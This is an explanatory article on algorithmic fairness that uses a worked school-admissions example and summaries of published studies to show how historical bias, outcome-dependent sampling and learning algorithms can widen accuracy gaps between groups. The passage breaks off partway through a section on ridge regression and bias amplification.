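# How sampling can turn a small historical bias in training data into a larger loss of model accuracy

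## Historical bias, sampling and accuracy explained

Machine learning builds a prediction rule from past records. Records about people often contain differences between groups. For example, one group may have repaid more of its loans or passed more of its exams, and part of that difference may come from how lenders or schools treated the groups. In algorithmic fairness, the field that studies how automated decisions affect different groups, *historical bias* is a difference that comes from past social conditions or treatment and existed before anyone sampled the data. Sampling then determines which records reach the model. Files go missing, universities hold grades only for the students they admitted, and engineers discard records to balance a dataset. This can change the size of the gap in the data, and with it the number of mistakes a model makes about each group. Researchers disagree about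 how often sampling turns a modest gap into a large loss of accuracy, and about whether sampling is a cause at all when a model does much worse on one group.

### A school and its model

Suppose a school predicts which applicants to an advanced course would pass the final exam, and uses the predictions to decide who gets a place. For each past student, the school has *features*, such as attendance and earlier marks, and a *label*, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, which here is pass or fail. The school fits the model on *training data* and holds back *test data* to check the predictions on other students. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives an example that splits 1,000 records into 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model and 300 for the final test.

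In the usual training method, an algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the one with the smallest average error on the training data (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022, *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*). A large group affects that average more than a small one.

Suppose the students fall into two groups, A and B, and that 60 of every 100 students in A passed, compared with 50 of every 100 in B. The *odds* of passing are the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, so they are 60/40, or 1.5, in A and 50/50, or 1, in B. Odds are useful here because some kinds of sampling change them in a very simple way.

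Now the school tests its model on 100 students from each group. The model predicts a pass for 64 students in A and 40 in B. The difference, 24 percentage points, is the *selection-rate gap* (many papers call it the demographic parity difference). *Accuracy* is the share of predictions that are correct. If 84 predictions are correct in A and 76 in B, the *accuracy gap* is 8 points, which the overall accuracy of 80% doesn't show. Of the 24 errors in B, 17 might be students who passed although the model predicted a fail. One gap can change without the other, so a model that predicted 50 passes in each group would have no selection-rate gap but could still be wrong far more often in B than in A.

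All of these figures depend on the test data. If the school draws its test records from the same faulty sample as its training records, a bad model can look fine. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoid this problem by distorting only the training data and leaving the test set unchanged. Test records sampled without the distortion under study are *trusted test data*. They are often hard to get outside experiments.

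### A gap that outlives its cause

*Hidden Bias*, an interactive article that Adam Pearce wrote in 2020 for Google's PAIR research group, uses simulated college grades to show how a model can carry a historical gap into its predictions. The model predicts applicants' college grades. Students in the simulation usually do better in high school than in college, so the model learns to adjust its predictions down. It also learns to predict lower grades for women, because a sexist college culture has lowered their grades. When the culture improves, the model still predicts higher grades for men because it was fitted to the old records.

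Deleting gender from the records may not help, because a model with enough other details about each student can infer it. Similarly, when Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) built a group difference into applicants' skills in a simulation for *Bias on Demand*, hiding the group from the model had no effect.

Google PAIR also presents the reverse case, in which an alumni interviewer gives lower scores to applicants from poor households, although income has no effect on grades in college. Giving the model each student's household income makes it fairer and more accurate, because it can use the true grades to correct for the interviewer's bias. This correction fails if the grades, which serve as the training labels, also reflect historical bias, because the data contain nothing to correct them against.

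Suresh and Guttag count thirty-year-old data about Boston as unrepresentative of Boston today. By that standard, the data on women in the first case has two faults: sexism created the gap in grades, and the records are so old that the gap no longer matches the present. If the culture had not changed, the predictions would have been accurate but almost as objectionable.

### Three histories behind one pass rate

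Suresh and Guttag define historical bias as bias that arises even with perfect measurement and sampling. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it more briefly as data that "faithfully records an unjust world". The definition separates historical bias from measurement and sampling errors, which can produce exactly the same pattern in the data.

Suppose that with equal teaching 60 of every 100 students in group B would pass, the same as in group A, but the school's training data shows a 50% pass rate for B. If B had worse teachers and only 50 of every 100 students passed, the difference is historical bias. If 60 passed but a clerk recorded ten of them as fails, it is label error. If 60 passed and all the results were recorded correctly, but the school kept only 40 of the 60 pass records and all 40 fail records, the data shows 40 passes among 80 students. This is *sampling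 bias*, which covers any way of collecting or keeping records that makes the training data differ from the population the model will serve.

These histories can produce the same pass rate but affect accuracy differently. If B's teaching stays bad, the 50% is correct for next year's students, and a model trained on it need not lose any accuracy. If the 50% came from a clerical error or a skewed sample, it was wrong from the start. Historical bias alone can therefore produce a large gap in selection rates with no loss of accuracy. A small bias leads to a large loss of accuracy only when combined with something else, such as a change in the world, a bad label, a distorted sample, or an algorithm that exaggerates the gap.

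One name for label error is label bias. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) uses the term when the recorded label is only a stand-in for the thing of interest and the link between the two differs systematically across groups. For example, arrests are a poor stand-in for crime where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. The damage depends partly on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers relabelled a random 25% of the ill patients in one group as healthy, trained disease classifiers on the result and tested them on clean data. When the groups were hard to distinguish in the images, accuracy for the mislabelled group mostly recovered, because the model applied the correct pattern from the other group to it. As the groups became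 easier to distinguish, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further.

### How a sample can change

A school can lose records in at least three ways, and much of the literature's confusion comes from putting them all under "underrepresentation".

Sampling can lose records of one group at random. If half of the 1,000 files on group B are passes and a flood destroys 800 files at random, the remaining 200 will contain about 100 passes and 100 fails. This is *random undersampling*, which reduces the group's share of the data but changes its pass rate only by chance. Baumann and colleagues hold that such a loss cannot create a disparity by itself, though it may worsen an existing one.

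In *outcome-dependent selection*, the chance of keeping a record depends on whether the student passed, and the effect may differ between groups. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) prove in *How to be fair?* that this kind of selection multiplies a group's odds of passing by a constant. In the example above, where 40 passes survive, the odds drop from 1.5 to 1, so the constant is two thirds. Such selection can happen without any intent to harm. For example, *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) mentions medical datasets that clinicians assemble by hand with equal numbers of healthy and diseased cases, however common the disease really is.

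The school may instead have exam results only for applicants who scored above 70 on an entrance test, because it rejected the others. These results are *selective labels*, outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision let through. If the score alone decided who got in, the pass rate at each score above 70 is still correct, and the problem is that the school has no results for scores of 70 or below.

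Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe an older scheme by the computer scientist Bianca Zadrozny that classifies selection by whether it depends on the features, the outcome, both or neither. They study selection that depends on the features, which they call the most important case in practice. Favier and colleagues assume nearly the opposite, that selection depends on group and outcome and that the remaining features hardly matter. Both papers use the term "selection bias", but a result about one kind of selection can easily fail for the other, which partly explains why the field's findings seem to conflict.

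### Two lists of origins

Suresh and Guttag sort sources of harm by the stage of machine learning at which they arise. Three arise in the data: historical bias, representation bias (the sample contains too little of some part of the population) and measurement bias (a feature or label is a poor stand-in for what it should measure). Later, aggregation bias comes from fitting one rule to groups that need different rules, and learning bias comes from training choices that widen differences in performance. Evaluation bias comes from a test set that does not resemble the people the model will serve, and deployment bias comes from using a model for a purpose it was not designed for.

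The biases in the list need different remedies. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical researcher whose model misses heart attacks in women. She adds more records of women with heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague has a hiring model that gives women low ratings. He also collects more records of women, but his model doesn't improve, because his labels are human ratings, which are prejudiced in the new records too. Kirat and colleagues agree that more data can make up for a skewed sample but cannot cure historical or measurement bias. Suresh and Guttag do allow that a deliberately uneven sample might offset a historical gap.

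Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, start from the model's output. They distinguish outcome disparity, where predictions for a group depart from an ideal distribution, from error disparity, where errors are larger for one group. The selection-rate gap and the accuracy gap are simple versions of these. They then name four origins. Label bias and selection bias lie in the data. Semantic bias lies in the numerical representations of words that language software uses, which may tie "doctor" to "he". Overamplification arises in training, when a model takes a small real difference between groups and makes it much larger in its predictions. For the two origins in the data they give a table of combinations:

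| | Labels incorrect | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Sample not representative** | selection bias and label bias | selection bias |
| **Sample representative** | label bias | no bias |

For Suresh and Guttag, a school with complete files, correct marks and a long record of neglecting group B is a clear example of historical bias. Yet the same school would seem to belong in the bottom right corner, under "no bias". Shah and colleagues can avoid this conflict because they let researchers choose the ideal distribution against which to judge the data, though they admit that people may not agree on one.

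### When a gap counts as bias

Calling B's lower pass rate a bias is a claim about what the rate would have been without unfair treatment, which no dataset records. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) named the competing assumptions, and those names are still used. They distinguish the qualities a college would like to base its decision on, such as ability or perseverance, from the test scores and grades it can observe. Under "what you see is what you get", the observations closely match the qualities. Under "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same underlying qualities, so a gap in scores comes from how the scores arise.

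Each assumption justifies a different policy. If the scores are sound, a college treats people fairly by treating similar scores similarly. If the groups are really equal, equalising their outcomes avoids discrimination. Either policy is unfair if its assumption is wrong. For example, Friedler and colleagues point out that equalising outcomes between groups that do differ discriminates against the more able one.

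Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, object that "we're all equal" runs two claims together. Groups might have equal potential at birth, or equal ability by the time they apply. Between the two comes what they call life's bias, the effect of schools, family income and the like, and they leave open whether all of it is unjust. Baumann and colleagues apply the distinction to a gap in scores on the SAT, the American admissions test. If the scores reflect real skills and the groups began with equal potential, the gap is historical bias. If the skills are equal and the test misjudges one group, the same gap is measurement bias. (Favier and colleagues use "We're All Equal" for a different idea, that people with the same features have the same chance of a good outcome whatever their group.)

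In the school example, what counts as distortion depends on this judgement. Suppose sampling happens to raise B's recorded pass rate from 50% to 60%. Someone who trusts the original records will call the new sample skewed, while someone who blames the teaching may say it is closer to the truth.

### Where the disagreement lies

One view is that sampling enlarges the bias. A school that keeps records of some outcomes more often than others, and does so unevenly between groups, can turn a gap of a few points into a wide one before training starts. Another view is that the learning algorithm enlarges the bias, since it may exaggerate a slight difference even in a sound sample. Some results suggest that neither view holds in general, because selection can also cancel or reverse a historical gap, depending on which records are missing.

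Views differ on whether a group's share of the data matters much. Laws and standards treat it as central, whereas Ceccon and colleagues found that it matters less than people usually say. Researchers also measure *bias amplification* differently. The term means a larger difference between groups in predictions or errors than a stated baseline would give, and researchers choose different baselines. In *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models*, Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues (2023) work out how much sampling bias there must be before an auditor can provably find it in a model's predictions. There is also disagreement about whether the effect grows when a model's decisions determine which records the next model learns from.

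## The view that selective sampling enlarges a small historical gap

Researchers who blame sampling describe two steps. First, past treatment leaves one group with slightly worse outcomes than another. Then whoever keeps the records loses more of that group's good outcomes than its bad ones. Neither step has to be large. If the group's true chance of a good outcome is only a little above one half, losing a modest number of records can make good outcomes the minority in the data. A model that predicts the more likely outcome will then be wrong about most of the group.

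The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may be a case of uneven record-keeping. The tax administration used a model to pick benefit recipients for fraud audits, and thousands of parents faced false accusations and demands for repayment. The model's data relied heavily on tips from citizens. Favier and colleagues think it plausible that people reported non-Dutch residents more readily than Dutch residents who had done the same thing. If so, fraud by non-Dutch residents was more likely to be recorded, which is outcome-dependent selection.

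Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, write that selection bias is common and often unavoidable in real data, and that developers rarely observe its cause. One of their examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital tool trained on data from just three healthcare systems. After its release across the United States, critics faulted it for generalising poorly. This is good evidence that narrow samples can do harm, but weaker evidence for the two-step process, because data from three healthcare systems can be unrepresentative without specifically losing one group's good outcomes.

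### From lost records to altered odds

The effect of outcome-dependent selection on the data follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information. Take the students in group B who share the same features x, such as the same attendance and earlier marks. Given that the school kept a student's record, the chance that the record shows a pass is

P(pass | kept, x, B) = P(kept | pass, B) × P(pass | x, B) / P(kept | x, B)

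The formula for a fail has "fail" in place of "pass" and the same denominator. Dividing one by the other removes the denominator and leaves

odds of passing in the sample = δ × odds of passing in the population

Here the constant δ in Favier and colleagues' theorem is the *selection ratio*, the chance that the school keeps a group B pass record divided by the chance that it keeps a group B fail record.

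The term P(kept | pass, B) does not depend on x, so the proof requires that a diligent student's record be as likely to survive as that of any other student in group B who passed. The result for group B as a whole does not require this assumption, since it only compares the number of passes and fails before and after records are lost.

Suppose the school keeps every fail in B but only 75% of the passes, so that δ is 0.75. Students with different true chances of passing then look like this in the data:

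| True chance of passing | True odds | Odds in the sample | Chance of passing in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 6.75 | 87.1% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.13 | 52.9% |
| 55% | 1.22 | 0.92 | 47.8% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.75 | 42.9% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 15.8% |

The order of the students stays the same, and the chances near one half fall the most. A model that predicts the more likely outcome predicts a pass only when the chance in the sample is above 50%. In B, a 50% chance in the sample now corresponds to true odds of 1/0.75, or 1.33, which is a true chance of 57.1%. The model therefore predicts failure for students in B whose true chance is between 50% and 57.1%, although they are more likely to pass. Its predictions for everyone else in B stay the same.

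Sharma and Deshpande (2023) base their proofs on this fact in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* They show that several common models of biased data, including some kinds of mislabelling, change the predicted probabilities but preserve the order of people within a group. The distortion therefore amounts to using a different cutoff for each group.

When the prediction switches for a student with a true chance of 55%, the model's accuracy for that student falls only from 55% to 45%. The loss is largest, at about 14 percentage points, for a student just under the shifted cutoff of 57.1%. In general, if a model fits the sample perfectly, selection can lower a group's accuracy by at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δ), and the loss comes near that limit only if almost everyone in the group is just under the shifted cutoff.

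Mislabelling records is worse than losing the same number of them. If a clerk recorded a quarter of B's passes as fails, a true chance of 90% would appear as 67.5%, compared with 87.1% if those records were missing. Favier and colleagues prove that this kind of label bias changes probabilities linearly, so even a student who is certain to pass appears to have only a 75% chance. Selection, by contrast, hardly changes the apparent chances of students whose results are nearly certain. The mislabelling also moves the cutoff to a true chance of 66.7%.

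### Four versions of one school

A very crude model can show the combined effect of history and sampling. Suppose each group has 2,000 students, and the model predicts whichever outcome is more common in the school's records for a student's group. In group A, 60% of students pass, and the school has all their records. In group B, either 60% pass (no historical gap) or 55% pass (a small gap). The school either has all of group B's records or has lost those of a quarter of the students who passed. Accuracy here covers all 2,000 students in each group, including those whose records are missing.

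| B's true pass rate | B's records | B's pass rate in the sample | Prediction for B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | complete | 60% | pass | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 55% | complete | 55% | pass | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 60% | 75% of passes | 52.9% | pass | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| 55% | 75% of passes | 47.8% | fail | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

With the small historical gap alone, the accuracy gap is 5 points. With the lost records alone, it is zero, because 900 passes outnumber 800 fails and the prediction doesn't change. With both, there are 825 passes and 900 fails, so the prediction for B changes to fail and the accuracy gap triples to 15 points. This can be called amplification or the addition of two separate causes, depending on the baseline.

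Adding selective sampling to the historical bias also changes the kind of mistake the model makes. With historical bias alone, the model wrongly predicts a pass for the 900 students in B who fail. With both distortions, it wrongly predicts a fail for the 1,100 who pass, so none of them gets a place if the school uses the predictions to allocate places. The selection-rate gap rises from zero to 100 percentage points.

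The school would see only part of this loss of accuracy in its own files. "Fail" is correct for 900 of the 1,725 surviving records from B, so the model appears to be 52% accurate when its real accuracy is 45%.

A small historical gap matters in this example because it reduces the share of B's pass records that the school can lose before the prediction flips. If B passes at 60%, the school can lose up to a third of them. At 55% it can lose about 18%, and at 51% only about 4%. The best argument for the view is probably that losing the same share of passes from both groups can reverse the prediction for one group but not the other.

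### One cutoff for both groups

A rule can also select groups at different rates while applying the same standard to everyone. Suppose the school selects everyone who scores above a single cutoff on a test. Scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread, but B's mean is 0.2 standard deviations below A's, which is 3 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 points.

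| Cutoff | Share of A above it | Share of B above it | Ratio of A to B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's mean | 50.0% | 42.1% | 1.19 | 7.9 points |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 15.9% | 11.5% | 1.38 | 4.4 points |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.64 | 0.9 points |

As the cutoff rises, the ratio grows because the upper tail of a bell curve thins out faster and faster, so a small shift in the mean removes a larger fraction of the people above the cutoff. The absolute difference shrinks because hardly anyone in either group clears a high cutoff. Whether strict selection magnifies the gap therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference. If the two groups are equally large, B makes up 38% of the people above the highest cutoff in the table.

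A cutoff like this can also produce uneven selection ratios. Suppose students pass by scoring above A's mean, and the school's archive keeps every fail but only the prize-winning passes, those more than two standard deviations above that mean. The archive holds 4.6% of A's passes and 3.3% of B's. Although the rule is the same for both groups, it lowers the odds of passing in the archive more for B than for A.

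But the calculation supports the view less when the training data contain only people who cleared the cutoff. A cutoff two standard deviations above A's mean widens the relative gap between the two groups' selection rates, but it shrinks the gap between the average scores of selected students to about 0.02 standard deviations, a tenth of the original 0.2. The wider gap will be present in the data for a model trained to predict who gets selected, while the data for a model trained to predict how selected students perform will mostly reflect the smaller one.

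### How missing successes mislead training

Blum and Stangl (2019) give the best-known theoretical version of the argument in *Recovering from Biased Data*. They assume that each group has a best possible rule for predicting outcomes from the available features. Even this rule is wrong for a random fraction η of people, because the features don't fully determine the outcome. Each positive example (a record with the good outcome) from group B stays in the training data with probability β. All negative examples stay, so β corresponds to δ.

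If η were zero, losing records of passes would do no harm given enough data. Everyone the best rule marks as a likely pass would have passed, so the surviving records in that region, however few, would all be passes. When the rule makes some errors, passes and fails mix in the same region, and losing passes can leave fails in the majority.

Blum and Stangl illustrate this with η and β both equal to one third. In the school example, suppose B has 1,800 students and the best rule marks half of them as promising. Of the 900 promising students, 600 pass and 300 fail. Of the other 900, 300 pass and 600 fail. The school then keeps a third of the passes, leaving 200 passes and 300 fails among the promising students. A model trained in the ordinary way now predicts a fail for everyone in B. Accuracy on all of B falls from 66.7% to 50%, while accuracy in A stays at 66.7%.

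The switch happens once β falls below η/(1 − η), which is one half in this example. This example has no historical gap, so severe selection can produce a large accuracy gap by itself. In the four-case school, the sampling was milder and had no effect without the historical gap. The two examples differ only in how far the odds started from the cutoff and how much the selection changed them.

### Equal opportunity as a repair

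Blum and Stangl's remedy is to require *equal opportunity*, which means that among people who have the good outcome, the model must predict it for the same share of each group. They prove that this requirement can restore the best rule and so raise accuracy on the real population, although people usually expect such fairness requirements to lower accuracy.

The requirement works for two reasons. First, the best rule still satisfies it on the damaged data, because random loss removes the same fraction of passes from the promising students as from the rest. In the example, the rule identified 600 of B's 900 passes before the loss and 200 of the remaining 300 afterwards, which is two thirds both times, as in A. Second, a model that predicts a fail for everyone in B would have to do the same in A, where the data are sound and doing so would add many errors.

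For this to succeed, A's data must outweigh B's. If r is B's share of the population, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0

The first term is the accuracy the model would lose in A by predicting a fail for the promising students there. The second is the corresponding amount in B's damaged data, and it is negative when fails outnumber passes among the promising students in that data. With r at one quarter and η and β at one third, the sum is 0.250 − 0.028, well above zero. With the same r, if the best rule is wrong 45% of the time and only a tenth of B's passes survive, the sum is 0.075 − 0.099, which is negative, so the remedy fails. When η is below one third and B is the smaller group, the condition holds as long as some of B's passes survive and there is enough data.

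To prove this, Blum and Stangl show that any pair of rules that meets the requirement can be replaced by a simpler pair that makes no more errors on the damaged data. The simpler pair blends the best rule with a constant rule, either "everyone passes" or "everyone fails". The number of errors changes linearly with the proportions of the blend, so it is lowest at one end. The best rule therefore makes the fewest errors if it makes fewer than both constant rules, which the conditions in the full theorem require. Sharma and Deshpande derive the same conditions by a different method and prove them necessary as well as sufficient. They also extend the result to cases where some people's outcomes are harder to predict than others', and to other kinds of data and models if the best available rule is fair and robust.

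Blum and Stangl compare three repairs, each under three kinds of damage to B's records:

| Repair | Passes go missing | Passes recorded as fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | works under the condition above | works under a similar condition | works under two conditions |
| Equalised odds | works under the condition above | fails | fails |
| Reweighting B's records | works | works | fails |

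*Equalised odds* adds a second requirement, that the model wrongly predict the good outcome equally often in both groups. Reweighting counts each of B's recorded passes more than once, so that B's pass rate matches A's. Reweighting may not work when several distortions balance. Suppose a quarter of B would pass, the school loses two thirds of B's fails, and a clerk records half of B's passes as fails. B's recorded pass rate is still one quarter, so reweighting changes nothing, and half of the students who should be clear passes still appear as fails.

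Forcing equal selection rates does badly in Blum and Stangl's example. Suppose half of each group would pass, the features predict this perfectly, and half of B's passes are missing from the data. A perfect model then predicts a pass for half of A's sample but only a third of B's, so requiring equal rates on that sample rules it out. Favier and colleagues prove more generally that if selection harmed one group and not the other, a model that is fair in the population will normally still show a selection-rate gap on the selected data, and closing that gap moves the model away from the fair one. However, Sharma and Deshpande find conditions under which requiring equal selection rates can recover the best rule.

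Reweighting looks better in theory. Favier and colleagues show that a standard version multiplies the odds by exactly the factor needed to undo a certain kind of selection. But when they tested it on simulated data with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, it did worse than they expected from the theory. They suspect the random forest responds weakly to the weights but have no firm explanation.

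### When the repair fails

Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data and equal true pass rates in the two groups. Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested both assumptions in simulations. They used equalised odds, which in theory should also work when positive examples go missing. One fifth of the simulated people belonged to the disadvantaged group, the best rule was wrong 40% of the time, and the model was simple, with seven parameters.

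The repaired model agreed with the best rule on 98% of test cases when trained on 30,000 records, 94% with 3,000, and 84% with 300. At 3,000 records, ordinary training did better than the repair when a fifth or less of the group's positives were missing. So the repair worked best when the dataset was large and many positives were missing. A school with a few hundred files and a mild distortion might get a less accurate model by using it.

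The assumption of equal pass rates is a bigger problem here, since a historical gap is a difference in pass rates. Akpinar and colleagues varied the share of each group that the best rule marks as positive. In one case, that share was 50% in the disadvantaged group and 80% in the other, and 40% of the disadvantaged group's positives were missing. The repaired model then matched the best rule for only 42% of the disadvantaged group, below the 50% expected from a coin toss.

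The reason is that the best rule no longer meets the fairness requirement, which is that it correctly identify the same share of people with good outcomes in each group. With those numbers, it identifies 60% in one group and 86% in the other. If the groups' rates differed by only a few points, the mismatch would be much smaller, but Akpinar and colleagues conclude that exact recovery fails whenever the rates differ at all. Blum and Stangl defend their assumption of equal rates by pointing to offences that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. In such cases the gap is in the records. The theorem doesn't apply where past treatment has changed people's actual outcomes.

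The repair also relies on the good outcomes going missing at random. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, study data in which earlier decisions determined who was included, as in lending, policing, child welfare and bail. Suppose a bank was stricter with one group. The members it approved were unusually strong applicants, so if 80% of the good borrowers among them clear a score threshold, a smaller share of the good borrowers in the whole group will clear it. In a simulation of 100,000 loan applicants, Kallus and Zhou set thresholds that satisfied equal opportunity among past borrowers. For every threshold in the favoured group, the matching threshold for the disadvantaged group was higher than the one calculated from the full population. The model therefore still disadvantaged that group, even though it met the fairness criterion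 among past borrowers.

A small trusted sample can replace the assumption of equal pass rates. Diana and Tolbert (2024), in *Correcting Underrepresentation and Intersectional Bias for Classification*, use one to estimate how many positive examples each group has lost, and give the remaining positives more weight. In the school example, complete records from one year might show that 55% of B passes, while the ordinary files show 47.8%. The odds of passing are then 1.22 in the complete records and 0.92 in the ordinary files. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.75, so the school can count each remaining pass in B as four-thirds of a pass.

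Diana and Tolbert suggest the City University of New York as a possible source of such records. Its open admissions programme, which it planned to phase in from 1971 to 1975, guaranteed every high school graduate a place in a community college, so the records from those years should include students whom the usual process would have turned away. To handle people who belong to several groups, Diana and Tolbert assume that membership of one group is statistically independent of membership of another, which they admit may not hold in practice. It also seems optimistic to treat records from fifty years ago as a guide to today's applicants, because pass rates may have changed.

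### Conditions for a large effect

The selection has to be linked to the outcome, or to something that predicts it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which removing one group's members according to a feature that mattered for the outcome produced large gaps, both in the share of each group that the model accepted and in the share of deserving candidates that it recognised. Random losses did not have this effect. The person who discards the records therefore doesn't need to know who passed, since discarding the files of students with good attendance could have much the same effect if attendance predicts passing.

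Selection also changes predictions only for people near a cutoff. In the four-case school, everyone in B had the same predicted chance of passing, so all 2,000 predictions flipped together. Suppose instead that the model can use attendance, and that half of B attends regularly and passes 90% of the time, while the other half attends irregularly and passes 20% of the time. The group's pass rate is still 55%, and losing a quarter of the passes still lowers it to 47.8% in the data. But in that data regular attenders have an 87.1% chance of passing and the others 15.8%, so no prediction changes, and accuracy in B is 85% with or without the lost records. The better a model's features separate likely passes from likely fails, the fewer predictions selection can change.

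This weakens the view less than it might seem, because many institutions don't use a cutoff of one half. A school with few places admits applicants in ranked order until the places run out, so the effective cutoff could be 88%. A student in B with a true chance of 90% would then appear to have a chance of 87.1% and lose the place to a student in A with a true chance of 88%. Selection of this kind always does some harm to a ranking across groups if people's true chances are close enough together. The amount of harm depends on how many people are close to the last place, which can't be determined from a group's pass rate alone.

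Experiments on two real criminal justice datasets, COMPAS and the New York police's stop-and-frisk records, supported Ravishankar and colleagues' results on how sampling bias carries over into predictions.

Evidence from schools is more ambiguous. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied written answers to the California Science Test, which students take in eighth grade. Human raters had scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14% of the answers, and on the median question, only 3.76% of their answers got the top score. For each of five questions, the researchers trained a language model to score answers, using about 1,400 examples. On all five, the gap in top scores between English learners and other students was wider in the model's scores than in the human scores, by 3.4% to 9.0%, or roughly one percentage point.

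They then added 20 real top-scoring answers by English learners to each training set. This is outcome-dependent selection in the group's favour, so it should narrow the gap if the sampling view is right. The gap widened less than before on four of the five questions, though only barely less on one of those, and slightly more on the fifth. The results also varied considerably between training runs. Copying the group's existing top-scoring answers also raises its odds of a top score in the data, but this helped less consistently and clearly made the widening worse on one question.

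The original training sets were drawn at random from the full collection of answers, so no one had filtered out English learners' good answers before the model widened the gap. Wang and colleagues attribute the widening to training that minimises average error, which does little to teach a model to recognise a rare kind of good answer.

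## The view that the learning algorithm does the enlarging

Some researchers conclude from results like those of Wang and colleagues that the learning algorithm enlarges the bias. A model has to fit one rule to everybody, and in their view the rule tends to suit whichever group is easier to predict. The data on English learners are a poor test of this idea, because the group was small and few of its students had top scores. A better test needs groups of equal size in which each outcome is equally common.

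In 2017, Zhao and colleagues found that an image-labelling model exaggerated associations already present in its data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, removed such associations and tested whether a performance gap remained.

### Each group alone, then both together

Bell and Sagun first cut the groups to the same size. They train a model on group A alone and test it on A, then do the same for B. The difference in accuracy is the gap to expect if one group is simply harder to predict. Then they train the same kind of model on both groups together and measure the gap again. They call any increase in the gap *difficulty amplification*. The amplification factor, k, is the second gap divided by the first.

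The school's model in the first section was right for 84% of group A and 76% of group B, a gap of 8 points. Suppose that separate models for each group would have been right for 83% of A and 77% of B, a gap of 6 points. Then k is 8/6, or about 1.33, and joint training has raised accuracy for A by 1 point and lowered it for B by 1 point.

The first experiments used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in broad categories. The easy group consisted of flowers and aquatic mammals, and the hard group of medium-sized mammals and carnivores. Half of each group had one label and the other half had another, so knowing the group gave no clue to the label. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image-recognition network, eventually classified every training image in both groups correctly. On new images, its accuracy gap between the groups was larger than with separate training, mostly because it did worse on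 the hard group.

Across 30 such tasks, k was 1.19 ± 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.84 ± 0.04 for LeNet, a much simpler network. A gap of 10 points would become about 12 with ResNet-18 and 8 with LeNet. Simple models did badly on everything, so they had less room to do worse on one group, which makes LeNet's lower k less attractive. Widening ResNet-18 lowered k almost to 1. A penalty on how sharply the network's output changes with its input lowered k below 1, while weight decay, a common way of keeping a network's weights small, made almost no difference.

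Joint training uses twice as many images, but this probably doesn't explain the difference in accuracy, because the separately trained models were more accurate on average despite having less data. A more serious worry is that the joint task combines two unrelated distinctions under one pair of labels, whereas two groups of students sitting the same exam would have much more in common.

Bell and Sagun also trained ResNet-18 to sort faces into nine age ranges, using FairFace, a set of face images with race labels from annotators. They gave every racial group the same number of images and the same spread of ages. The model did worst on faces labelled black, and all but one of the accuracy gaps between that group and the others were wider than separate training would suggest. The gaps between faces labelled white and the other groups were all narrower than separate training would suggest. The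 gaps between the poorest quarter of households and the rest also widened on Dollar Street, a set of photographs of household objects from around the world. That test is weaker because the mix of objects differed between income groups and the network had already been trained on another image collection.

### A theory for balanced groups

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) express the comparison mathematically. They study models that predict a number, such as a student's exact mark, and assume that the mark is a weighted sum of the student's features plus random noise. The true weights, the amount of noise and the variation in the features may differ between groups.

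The method is *ridge regression*, which picks the weights that minimise

average squared error + λ × sum of the squared weights

The second term is a form of *regularization*, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Subramonian and colleagues vary the size of the model without changing the data by replacing the features with a chosen number of random mixtures of them, a step called random projection. The model has one adjustable parameter for each mixture, which makes it a crude stand-in for a neural network of that size.

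They then define three quantities, where "error" is the expected squared distance from the noise-free mark:

- The *expected difficulty disparity* (EDD) is the difference between the error of A's own model on A and that of B's own model on B.
- The *observed difficulty disparity* (ODD) is the difference between the joint model's errors on A and on B.
- The *amplification of difficulty disparity* (ADD) is ODD divided by EDD, so a value above 1 means amplification.

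Their main theorem gives formulas for these errors when the numbers of records, features and parameters all grow in fixed proportion. The formulas closely matched simulations with only 400 records.

Amplification can occur when the groups are balanced. Suppose that A and B have the same true weights and the same noise, but A's features have twice the variance. Noise makes the joint model's weights slightly wrong, and the same wrong weights cause twice the squared error in A because they multiply features that vary more. When each group has its own model, the greater variation in A also makes A's weights easier to estimate. Without regularization, and with fewer features than records, the two effects cancel exactly, so EDD is zero even though ODD is not.

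The size of the effect depends on the number of features. For an unregularized model with d features and n records, the error due to noise is

noise variance × d / (n − d − 1)

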